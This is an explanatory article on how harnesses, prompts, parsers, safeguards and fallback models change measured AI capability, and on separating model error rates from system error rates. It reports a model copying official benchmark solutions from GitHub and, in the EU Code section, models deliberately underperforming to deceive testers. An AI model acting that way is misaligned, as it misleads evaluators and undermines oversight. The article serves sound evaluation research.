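The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by putting in the numbers. For the second point, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in his What's new blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal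 Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, whatever went wrong along the way. The success is also evidence of the model's ability, since a model that picked tokens at random would have had practically no chance. Tao points out that about 1,300 separate quantities would have to be zero for a map like this to have a constant determinant, so brute force would be very unlikely to find one.

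But the result doesn't show how often the model fails. If it had a one in two chance of finding the map on each attempt, one or two attempts would probably have been enough. If the chance was one in 10,000, the model would still have had about a 63 percent chance of finding the same map within 10,000 attempts. The map also doesn't show how many other open problems people had tried without success, or how much the human guidance contributed. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. Someone who wanted to use Fable on a different conjecture would need to know these things to estimate the cost and the chance of success.

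### Proofs about programs

Programmers can use proof checkers too. In *formal verification*, a proof shows that a program meets its specification for every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs tried. A developer can rely on a program whose proof passes, no matter how many other programs and proofs failed, if the proof checker is sound and the computer runs the program as the proof assumes.

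However, a proof can't supply a missing requirement. A function that always returns an empty list produces an ordered list for every input, so a proof checker would correctly accept a proof of that. If a model writes the specification as well as the program and the proof, all three can be consistent with each other and still not be what the user wanted.

Models make errors when they write tests, which are partial specifications. In the study by Yu and colleagues, GPT-5's first set of extra tests caught wrong patches in 190 tasks and its final set did so in 251, so the first set missed every wrong patch in at least 61 tasks. GPT-5 also wrote tests that were too strict in 53 tasks. For ImpossibleBench, Claude Sonnet 4 had to change one expected result in each task so that the correct solution would fail. In 8.8 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, either that solution or a patch that changed nothing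 still passed. Error rates for formal specifications could be higher or lower.

A specification that is too loose is hard to notice because it makes the proof easier, while one that is too strict tends to get noticed because no one can prove that a correct program meets it. A reviewer can look for missing conditions by checking whether the specification accepts outputs that are known to be wrong. If a specification for sorting accepts an empty list as the result for [3, 1, 3], it needs another condition before anyone relies on the proof.

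## Products that make a model look less able than it is

The software around a model can make it look less able than it is, by presenting a task in a form the model handles badly or by losing a good answer. Users then see failures on tasks that the same model might complete in another product.

### Chess in a chat window

In a second post on chess, from November 2024, Dynomight attributed much of the gap in chess ability between gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and OpenAI's chatbots to the chat format. As Willison summarises it, a model that continues text is good at supplying the next move of a written game, but it plays much worse when the game is turned into a conversation.

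Two changes to the prompt made GPT-4o, a chat model, play chess almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Dynomight gave it three examples of a game with a valid next move, and asked it to repeat all the earlier moves before adding its own. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3, for instance, GPT-4o would write out those moves and then "Nc6". This puts the new move at the end of a written game, as in the game records that models are trained on. Neither change gave GPT-4o new information about the position, so the extra skill must have come from the model. Adding a list of the legal moves did give it information, but made its play worse.

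Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, but Willison found the results from prompts more convincing. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) had already examined fine-tuning with the chat version of GPT-3.5. Some prompts put the whole game in one message, while others alternated the moves between user and assistant messages. Among the prompts that reliably produced a reply in chess notation, the rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5 percent to about 25 percent.

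After fine-tuning, the differences between the single-message prompts largely disappeared, but the models trained on alternating messages still made more illegal moves. None of the fine-tuned models did as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which made illegal moves at most 0.25 percent of the time. The fine-tuning may have been too brief or too limited to recover the skill. The chat model may also have lost some of it when OpenAI trained it to be a chatbot, in which case a better prompt couldn't bring it all back.

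A prompt can't recover a skill that a model never had. Willison noted that no other company's models had yet shown any talent for chess, and that GPT-4's training data included records of games by players rated 1800 or higher. The forum user Rauno added that in Dynomight's first tests, the gap in playing strength between text-continuing and chat versions was much smaller for other companies' models. Those models probably played badly in both forms because they had never learned to play well.

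The way a harness presents the board can still affect how well later models play. In the 30-game tests of *LLM Chess*, o4-mini scored 15 points higher when the harness drew the board with letters than when it used chess symbols. Grok 3 Mini's results hardly changed.

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested six automatic methods of improving the prompts given to eight models for solving chess puzzles. Some models improved, some stayed the same and some got worse. The methods started from a single plain instruction, so the gains don't show how much the methods would add to a carefully written prompt.

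With that plain instruction, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor gave illegal moves 9 percent of the time, even though the prompt listed every legal move. Some of these may have been good moves in the wrong format, because the harness required each move in JSON and counted as wrong any reply it couldn't parse.

### The same weights at different providers

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K2, so any company can run the model and sell access to it. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, Moonshot AI says that the model performed inconsistently across providers and that customers had no easy way to check. It therefore released a verifier, a set of test requests that anyone can send to a provider.

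The verifier mainly checks tool calls, such as requests for a web search. Its *trigger F1* measures whether the model calls tools at the right times. It combines precision, the share of the model's calls that it should have made, with recall, the share of the needed calls that it did make. *Schema accuracy* is the share of calls in the required format. Moonshot supplies results from its own service for calculating the F1, so the score seems to measure agreement with that service rather than whether each call was useful.

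vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's results using vLLM, a free program for running language models. Each run had about 4,000 requests.

| | Tool calls attempted | Valid | Failed | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,286 | 1,286 | 0 | 100% |
| vLLM before the repairs | 248 | 218 | 30 | 87.9% |
| vLLM after the repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 | 318 | 76.0% |

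Before the repairs, the main problem was that the model hardly ever called a tool. When it did, the call was valid more often than after the repairs, so a developer who looked only at schema accuracy would have preferred the broken version.

The most damaging fault was a missing marker at the end of the prompt. A chat model needs this marker to open the assistant's turn, and the setting `add_generation_prompt` adds it. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the settings that a model's prompt-building function lists by name. Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all for extra settings, so vLLM dropped it without warning. The prompt then stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the text instead of replying.

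The engineer found this fault by building the prompt separately and sending it straight to the model, which made most of the failures disappear. Moonshot then listed the setting by name, and the engineer proposed changing vLLM to let standard settings through.

Another fault affected conversations where an earlier tool call had no accompanying text. vLLM turned the empty text into a list, but Kimi's template was written for plain text and copied the list into the prompt as `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`. Moonshot changed the template to accept both forms.

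The last fault was in the parser. Kimi's tool calls have labels such as `functions.search:2`. When the conversation contained labels from another system, such as `search:0`, the model sometimes imitated them and wrote `search:2`. The parser required the dot, so it threw away a call that was otherwise valid. Moonshot's own service prevents this by renaming old labels before the model reads them. The Kimi team advised other providers to do the same, and the engineer proposed a more tolerant parser.

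After Moonshot's updates, the number of valid calls rose from 218 to 1,007, and the trigger F1 was 83.6 percent. The post's text gives slightly different final figures of 971 valid calls and 316 failures. Some of the remaining failures were calls to tools that weren't available in the current request, such as an image generator that had appeared earlier in the conversation.

Moonshot's service avoids this kind of error with a component called the Enforcer. According to the post, the Enforcer uses constrained decoding to limit the model to the tools in the request, and vLLM had no equivalent. In the original comparison, faulty prompts made Kimi K2 look much worse on vLLM than it was, while the Enforcer and the renamed labels made it look more reliable on Moonshot's service. Moonshot's perfect score doesn't show how often the model would have chosen an unavailable tool without the Enforcer,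 or whether the tool it called instead was the right one.

The repaired vLLM run, in which 24 percent of calls failed, gives a better estimate of the model's own error rate. Even that figure may be too high if vLLM had other faults. Running Moonshot's service without the Enforcer would give a cleaner comparison.

Groq, another provider, had not yet released constrained decoding at the time, as it told a customer in *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with json_schema*, an October 2025 thread on its forum. The customer was getting errors when asking Kimi K2 to label the mood of a conversation. The prompt listed 16 moods, but the schema allowed only "angry", so when Kimi K2 answered "happy", Groq's service returned an error.

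The conversation was a friendly chat in a bar, so "happy" was a sensible answer, although "angry" was the only one allowed. The customer pointed out that other providers always return an allowed value. Constrained decoding would have done so here by changing the answer to "angry", which would also have removed the error message. Groq suggested a prompt that named "angry" as the only permitted answer, and this worked about 30 times in a row.

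Moonshot later extended its verifier to other kinds of task. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that users had reported strange benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, and that wrong sampling settings caused many of them. Moonshot's service now enforces the right settings, but the company still found widespread differences between its own service and others. The new tests include competition maths problems with long answers, which can expose faults that short answers don't. Moonshot competes with the providers it tests, so it has an interest in the results, but others can repeat most of the tests.

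### Changing only the harness

A coding agent needs some way to change files. OpenAI's Codex has the model write a patch in a special format. Anthropic's Claude Code has the model copy the old text exactly and supply the new text, and rejects the edit if a single space is wrong. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (Can Bölük, writing as _can1357, 2026) compares these methods with a new one, in which the harness puts a short tag such as `2:f1` on each line and the model refers to the tag instead of copying the line.

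For the tests, Bölük took files from React, a library for building websites, introduced a small bug into each, such as a missing early exit from a function, and described the bug in plain English. Sixteen models attempted 180 of these tasks three times with each method. Grok Code Fast 1, an xAI model, fixed 6.7 percent of the bugs when it had to write patches and 68.3 percent when it could use tags. Since the bugs were the same, most of its failures with patches came from writing the edit rather than finding the fix.

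Bölük invented the tags. The edit format matters more than usual in tasks that need only one small change. The scoring also compared each file with the original, so a correct fix that differed from it could count as a failure.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two harnesses that handle an agent's growing record of commands and test results differently. The first kept the whole record in the prompt, and the run ended when the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, was full. The second shortened old results and stepped in when the model kept repeating a failing command. With a small window of 20,480 tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first harness and 72 with the second.

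The two configurations did about equally well with a context window of 262,144 tokens, so the simpler one had hidden some of the model's ability only when space was short. Lewis built the harness. The experiment changed several features at once, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

Comparisons between complete harnesses are harder to interpret. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9 percent in a standard harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. Smaller gaps may be due to chance, because an agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks on every run.

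In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) repeated runs with nothing changed to measure how much results vary by chance. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun changed the result on 13 percent of the tasks. Switching harnesses among Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent also changed 13 percent, while switching to a different model changed 26 percent.

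Some pairings of model and product still did badly. Qwen3.8-27B solved 78.2 percent of a larger set of 445 tasks in Claude Code and 70.1 percent in OpenCode. When a reply reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended with a cut-off reply, and 33 of them failed.

Liu and Han then raised the maximum reply length and reran 73 tasks on which OpenCode had cut off replies. Successes rose from 86 to 99 in 146 attempts. This adds six or seven tasks per run, or about 1.5 points over the whole set, so the cut-offs may explain only part of the difference. OpenCode also wasn't worse for every model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

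*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports an even smaller average effect. Across three open models and three harnesses, the choice of harness explained 0.3 percent of the variation in results, the choice of model 2.7 percent and the task 32 percent. But one of the models, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two. Thirteen attempts also failed because two of the harnesses used a different copy of Node, which runs JavaScript, than the grading software did. The agents had rebuilt part of the project with the harness's copy, and the grader crashed.

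Strong models can often work around a missing tool. When Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 hard tasks stayed within one task of its usual results, presumably because it could still edit files with shell commands. Bölük found that the weakest models gained the most from a better edit format.

### Task demands and smaller models

Psychologists who study children call the incidental requirements of a test, such as remembering several instructions or holding back a first response, *task demands*. These demands can hide what a child knows, much like Firestone's performance constraints. Hu and Frank tested whether they affect small models more than large ones in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024).

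Researchers gave 13 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, more and less demanding versions of the same tasks. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people say $3. In the more demanding version, the model had to write the answer. In the less demanding version, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to $1.50 and $3. For grammar, the more demanding task was to say which of two sentences was better. In the less demanding version, the researchers measured which sentence the model gave a higher probability.

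The models generally did better on less demanding tests. For grammar, number patterns and predicting the last word of a passage, the gap between the less and more demanding tests was larger in smaller models. For problems like the one about the coat, the difference in the gap between small and large models wasn't statistically significant. In the Pythia family of models, the gap was roughly the same at every size. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on number patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training, and the less demanding tests detected its abilities earlier.

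A less demanding test can also make guessing easier. A model that knows nothing about number patterns will sometimes pick the right answer from a list, but it will almost never write the right digits by chance. Guessing could therefore account for part of the small models' gap on that task. It can't explain the grammar results, because both versions of the grammar test were a choice between two sentences.

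A harness creates task demands when it requires a patch format, a JSON reply or a choice between several actions. If those demands lower a small model's score more than a large one's, a test in that harness will exaggerate the gap in their ability to do the underlying task. The models Hu and Frank tested are now old and had no chat training, so the effect could be quite different in size in current products. Task demands also don't explain every failure. In the vLLM case, the model produced a valid tool call and the parser discarded it.

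### Requests that go to a weaker model

Some products limit a model deliberately. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model but that Fable has stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

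According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the app usually sends a request to a weaker model if a classifier flags it. Claude Opus 5 answers flagged requests about biology, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive hacking. The app displays a notice, labels the answer with the model that wrote it, and stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The classifiers also read files and search results, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a switch. Anthropic advises against using Fable for professional biology research for now.

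Suppose a university tests the app on 100 biology questions. Fable answers 60 and gets 54 right, while Opus answers the other 40 and gets 28 right. The total of 82 percent is a fair measure of the product on these questions, but not of either model. From the labels, the university can work out that Fable got 90 percent of its questions right and that the app switched models 40 percent of the time.

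The test can't show how Fable would have done on the other 40 questions. Its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 54 percent, if it got them all wrong, to 94 percent, if it got them all right. The university can't assume that Fable would have scored 90 percent on those questions too, because the classifiers didn't select them at random. They may be harder, or about subjects the model knows better or worse.

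Programmers who use Fable through Anthropic's API, the interface for other software, have to set up the switch themselves. Without it, a blocked request returns a code for why the model stopped. A testing program that counted each such code as a wrong answer would report a score of 54 percent, and a reader might conclude that Fable was worse at biology than Opus.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that at launch Fable gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about developing the most advanced AI models. Anthropic disclosed this limit in a 319-page document, but the app didn't tell users when it applied. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's list of possible methods, which included changing the prompt and adjusting the model itself. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and,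 a day after launch, said it would make the limit visible. Such requests, when flagged, now go to Opus 5, and the user sees a notice.

Anthropic had estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, or one request in 3,300. A test of 1,000 typical requests would have had a 74 percent chance of including no affected requests. But an engineer who builds systems for training large models might have received weakened answers repeatedly. Because those answers weren't labeled, the engineer couldn't have told whether Fable lacked the knowledge or Anthropic had limited the model.

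## Measuring the model and the system separately

A user can judge a product's answers without knowing which part of the system was responsible for them, and people disagree about whether anyone needs to know.

### The model or the system

One view is that evaluations should judge the whole system, because that is what people use. If a check rejects a wrong answer, that answer harms nobody. The extra attempts take time and money, but a buyer can measure both from outside the system. A test with the checks switched off would measure a condition that no customer experiences. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* similarly reports each score for a "system", meaning a model, an effort setting and a harness together.

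The opposing view is that models don't stay in one system. Developers put the same model into several products, change harnesses, and remove checks to save time. Checks also sometimes fail. *DCAS* (2026) tested coding models in several harnesses, and every fine-tuned model did worse in at least one harness it wasn't trained in. Liu and Han report that the largest of these losses was 29 points. Someone who wants to misuse a model may also find a way around its safeguards, so the danger depends on what the model can do without them.

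Much of this disagreement is about which decision the measurement is for. The system's error rate is enough only as long as the model, the checks and the kind of requests stay the same.

| Decision | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Buying a product | The system's error rate, cost and delay on the buyer's own tasks |
| Replacing the model in a product | The new model's first-attempt error rate, and the share of its errors that the existing checks catch |
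| Removing a check | The error rate of the same system without that check |
| Judging dangerous capability | The most the model can do with good prompts and tools and without safeguards |

Model A from the earlier example is wrong on 40 percent of first attempts, although users see an error rate of only 6.25 percent. A buyer can ignore the 40 percent, but a developer who plans to drop the check can't, because users would then get all of those errors. A developer who wants to replace A with the better model B can't rely on B's score alone, because users may notice no improvement if the check catches a smaller share of B's errors.

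### Recovering hidden error rates from a log

A developer can get both numbers from ordinary use of the product. For every request, the log has to contain the check's decision and the model's first output, saved before any program repairs or rejects it. Someone who knows the right answers then examines a random sample of the outputs that the check accepted on the first attempt.

Suppose the check rejects 36 percent of first attempts, and the audit finds that 6.25 percent of the accepted outputs are wrong. If every rejected output really was wrong, then *b*, the chance that an output is wrong and the check catches it, is 0.36. The check accepts the other 0.64, which the audit divides into wrong outputs (*u*) and right ones (*a*):

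u = 0.64 × 0.0625 = 0.04

a = 0.64 × 0.9375 = 0.60

The first-attempt error rate is 0.36 + 0.04, or 40 percent, and the check catches 0.36/0.40, or 90 percent, of the errors.

The audit can be fairly small. If it finds 25 errors in 400 accepted outputs, the true error rate among them could plausibly be from about 4 to 9 percent. The first-attempt error rate would then be between about 39 and 42 percent, a narrow range because the log already contains most of the errors. If a check rejects few outputs, nearly all of the estimate would depend on the audit, and the sample would have to be larger.

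The calculation assumes that the check never rejects a right answer. To test this, the developer can audit some rejected outputs too. If a tenth of them are right, the model's first-attempt error rate is 36.4 percent instead of 40, and the check is wrongly rejecting 3.6 percent of all first attempts.

Including outputs from retries in the audit can distort the estimate of the model's first-attempt error rate. In the earlier example of a product with equal numbers of easy and hard requests, the check rejects 37 percent of first attempts, and the true first-attempt error rate is 45 percent. Retries add more answers to the hard requests, so with unlimited retries 19.8 percent of all final answers are wrong. Using that figure in the formula gives a first-attempt error rate of 49 percent. Using the 12.7 percent error rate among outputs accepted on the first attempt gives the correct 45 percent.

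Counting rejections requires the same care. With unlimited retries, the check in that example rejects 54 percent of all attempts, because the hard requests produce most of the attempts. A developer who counted every rejection, instead of only those on first attempts, would think the model is much worse than it is.

Auditors make mistakes as well. If they wrongly fail 3 percent of right answers and catch every wrong one, an observed error rate of 6.25 percent means a true rate of about 3.4 percent, so nearly half of the apparent errors are the auditors' own. METR allowed for this in its review of test-passing patches by mixing in human patches that the projects had already accepted. It also paid reviewers a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. But it had only four reviewers, from 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects, which shows how hard it is to find qualified auditors for specialised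 work.

### Switching checks on and off

A developer can't tell from a log what a mask or a list of legal moves in the prompt prevented, because the model never produced that output. To measure it, the developer has to run the same model on the same requests with and without the check.

When a product has several checks, their effects don't simply add up. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of requests right with no checks, 72 percent with a repair step, 85 percent with retries and 88 percent with both. The repair step adds 12 points by itself but only 3 when retries are already there, because retries fix many of the same errors. Someone deciding whether to remove the repair step from the finished product needs the 3-point figure. Two checks have four combinations to run and five have 32, so a developer might run only the full system, the system with each check removed in turn, and the model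 with no checks.

The effects of other settings also depend on the harness. Liu and Han turned off extended reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and ran it on 45 hard coding tasks. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. These differences amount to only a few tasks, so some may be luck.

Switching off internet access can be just as revealing. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which repairs the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, reports that a leading model copied the official solution from GitHub, a site where developers share code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The 237 are better evidence of what the model can program by itself, though it might have solved some of the others on another run.

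The two sides of a comparison should also get the same number of attempts. A system that gets ten tries with feedback will usually beat a single try, even if the feedback is useless. The fair comparison is with ten tries without feedback, as in Tang's chess experiment, where one model did better without it. For agents, which may take hundreds of steps per task, matching token budgets makes more sense.

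With constrained decoding, if the software gives access to token probabilities, the developer can record the feasible mass at each step, which is the total probability the model gives to the tokens the mask allows. A low value means the mask forced the answer on the model. If the probabilities aren't available, the developer can at least run a sample of requests without the mask to see how often the model's own output is invalid.

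### What happens when the harness changes

Researchers have made many comparisons of this kind with whole harnesses, and the results vary widely. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) collected 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Harnesses built for a particular task usually did better than a general-purpose one, scoring higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

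On a set of web-browsing tasks, Claude models did better in a harness called BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. A leaderboard that used only one harness would have favoured one company's models.

The researchers learned some of this only by reading the agents' logs. One harness for customer-service tasks included worked examples taken from the test itself. The researchers excluded its scores because they would have overstated the models' ability. On three other benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in about 40 percent of the tasks they failed. These obstacles may not have caused all of those failures, but a plain score counts every one against the model.

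The leaderboard's data can't fully separate the effects of models from those of harnesses, because the researchers didn't run every model in every harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which analyses a later and larger version of the data, points out that the models and harnesses overlap enough to partly separate their effects. Running every combination would be expensive.

*Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, reports that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that the largest gap between harnesses for a single model was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two sets of questions. A harness in which several agents planned, acted and rated each other's work helped Anthropic's models on those questions, but not Google's or OpenAI's.

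Readers can also mistake a change of harness for progress in the models. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores rose significantly in February 2026 when the organisation upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits. Epoch AI reran key models and stopped showing the older results by default. Otherwise, a reader could have compared an old model's score in the old harness with a new model's score in the new one, and credited the whole difference to the new model.

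### When the harness matters little

Other comparisons found almost no difference. *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) tested whether models could complete longer tasks in their developers' own coding products than in METR's general-purpose harnesses. METR resampled its results many times to see how much luck could matter. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's harness in 50.7 percent of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

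METR looked for faults that might have held the products back. Its scoring code had rejected some right answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. METR also gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, which barely changed the result. The products may also have done worse because people normally use them interactively. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply.

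Prompts can also have little effect on scores. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one of OpenAI's open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, the average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent. Repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

Many of the other comparisons were not repeated. In one of Liu and Han's tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempted 445 coding tasks in three harnesses, and the scores were within 0.2 points of each other. In a second run, one harness scored 3.4 points below another, which was statistically significant. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. A researcher who had done only the second run would have reported that the harness mattered. A test with 45 tasks would detect even a real difference of 13 points only about half the time.

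A poor connection between a harness and a benchmark can also produce a large gap in scores. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a complete one. The model was the same both times, so the lower score mostly reflected the minimal connection.

An average can hide effects that matter for particular models. *MedicalHarness* (2026) therefore divides the variation in scores into four parts, which come from the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and repeated runs. Suppose two models get these scores in two harnesses:

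| | Harness P | Harness Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70 | 60 |
| Model Y | 50 | 60 |

Moving from harness P to harness Q lowers model X's score by 10 points and raises model Y's by 10. The two changes cancel, so both harnesses average 60, and the harness has no average effect, only an interaction with the model. A developer who uses only X would lose 10 points if the equal averages led them to choose Q.

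In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the interaction between model and harness explained 0.36 percent of the variation in results, slightly more than the harness did by itself. Most of the variation came from task difficulty and chance. About a fifth of the rest involved the harness, which is less than the model's share but not negligible, even among three strong models that solved most of the tasks.

Weaker models may depend more on the harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. When it counted tasks on which a model scored at least 0.8, models with lower average scores varied more from harness to harness (the correlation between average score and variation was −0.73). When only full marks counted, the relationship disappeared (+0.16), so the pattern depends on how you define success.

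Epoch AI recommends comparing models in a standard harness, and testing leading products to find out what AI can currently do. A standard harness holds one important condition constant but may suit some models better than others. Testing products lets each model run in a harness made for it, but makes it harder to tell how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the harness.

### Scores with and without tools

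AI companies often report two scores for the same model on the same test, one with tools such as web search and one without. According to a Hacker News summary of Anthropic's *System Card*, Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored 59.0 percent without tools and 64.5 percent with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions.

The label "with tools" can cover many parts of a test setup. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page about the exam, lists what it meant for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model could search the web, open pages and run code, and the harness condensed the record of its work every 50,000 tokens, up to a total of 3 million. The testers blocked websites that discuss the exam's questions. Another Claude model read the transcripts for signs that Mythos Preview had found the answers online, and confirmed cases counted as wrong. The score could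 have been different with another search engine or a shorter list of blocked sites.

The score without tools is closer to a measure of the model alone, but the gap of 5.5 points also partly reflects the model's own skill. The model had to decide what to search for and which results to trust, and a less capable model might have gained nothing. The score with tools is the better guide for a product that includes web search, while the score without them is better for one that has to work offline.

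The same summary includes scores for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line, Fable scored 84.3 percent and Mythos 88.0. On SWE-bench Verified, their scores were half a point apart. Fable's stronger safeguards probably interfered more with the command-line tasks, some of which may resemble hacking.

Scores for Fable also depend on how testers count the requests it refuses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Claude Opus 4.8 answered those requests in its place, and much lower when testers scored the refusals as failures. Testing companies have begun to mention the fallback model in their labels. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the newest version first of 74 models and labels it "Max, Default Fallback",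 so the score is for a system that can contain more than one model.

### Testing for a model's full capability

A product's usual performance and the model's first unaided attempt are both the wrong measure of dangerous capabilities, because a criminal can write better prompts, add tools and try many times. *Elicitation* is researchers' term for getting a model to show everything it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* argues that tests for dangerous capabilities must examine models at the upper limit of their abilities.

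The EU has written this into its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter covers models that could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. Companies can sign the code or show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

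Appendix 3.2 of the Code commits signatories to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must minimise the risk of underestimating the model's abilities and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by doing badly on purpose. The methods it mentions include giving the model more computing time, adding tools and scaffolding, improving the prompts, and fine-tuning. At a minimum, the testing must match what a relevant attacker could do to bring out the model's abilities and how people are expected to use the model, including the tools and harnesses in planned products.

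Under the Code, testers should remove what holds the model back and add what helps it, rather than strip away everything around it. The chapter applies to providers of models, not systems, but those providers should also consider the software into which someone might build the model.

Measure 7.3 requires something like an on-and-off comparison, in which a company's report to the EU's AI Office must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model "fully elicited". Appendix 3.4 gives testers access, where appropriate, to the model's raw scores for each token and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It also requires a budget for finding and fixing software bugs and refusals that would make the model look less capable.

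Companies disclose some of this work. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives examples, such as flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 results. Pass@5 would overstate how well a chatbot gives medical advice, but it's a reasonable measure for an attacker who needs to succeed only once and can recognise success.

No test can prove that elicitation is complete, because somebody may later find a better prompt or harness. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger token budgets and let them resubmit answers, but it used only one simple harness and describes its results as a conservative lower bound. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for possible underestimation. METR's result with Claude Code and Codex is mildly reassuring, since these heavily engineered products revealed nothing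 that METR's simpler harnesses had missed. But Starace's 28-point gap shows that a tester who tried only one harness could be badly wrong.

### No raw condition

Even a test with every optional check removed needs a prompt, a temperature, a limit on answer length and a parser to read the answer, and each of these choices can change the score. The computer that runs the test can change it too. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allocations of computing resources after noticing that a strict memory limit can shut down a task when its memory use briefly spikes. The task then counts as a failure, although the model might have completed it.

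What counts as a first attempt isn't always clear. A model with extended reasoning may draft an answer, notice a mistake and rewrite it before giving the answer that the harness records as its first. Counting the discarded draft as an error would make the model look worse than one that makes the same mistakes without writing them down. Counting or ignoring these drafts can both work, as long as the tester states the choice and applies it to every model. Reporting results under several stated conditions also helps readers see how much the score depends on them.

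Outsiders have a harder problem because closed products don't show the model's first attempts. Researchers can often use supposedly the same model through the company's API, but the API may have its own checks and fallbacks. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice while keeping the same name. A difference between the product's results and the API's could therefore come from the product's harness or from a different model.

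If a provider charges for every attempt and retries until the check accepts an answer, a customer can estimate the rejection rate from the bill. For example, a customer who pays for 1.56 attempts per answer can work out that the check rejects about 1 − 1/1.56, or 36 percent, of attempts. That figure covers all attempts, so it will be too high for first attempts if some requests are much harder than others. If the provider charges a flat fee, the customer can't make this estimate, and only the provider's log can show how often the model was wrong.
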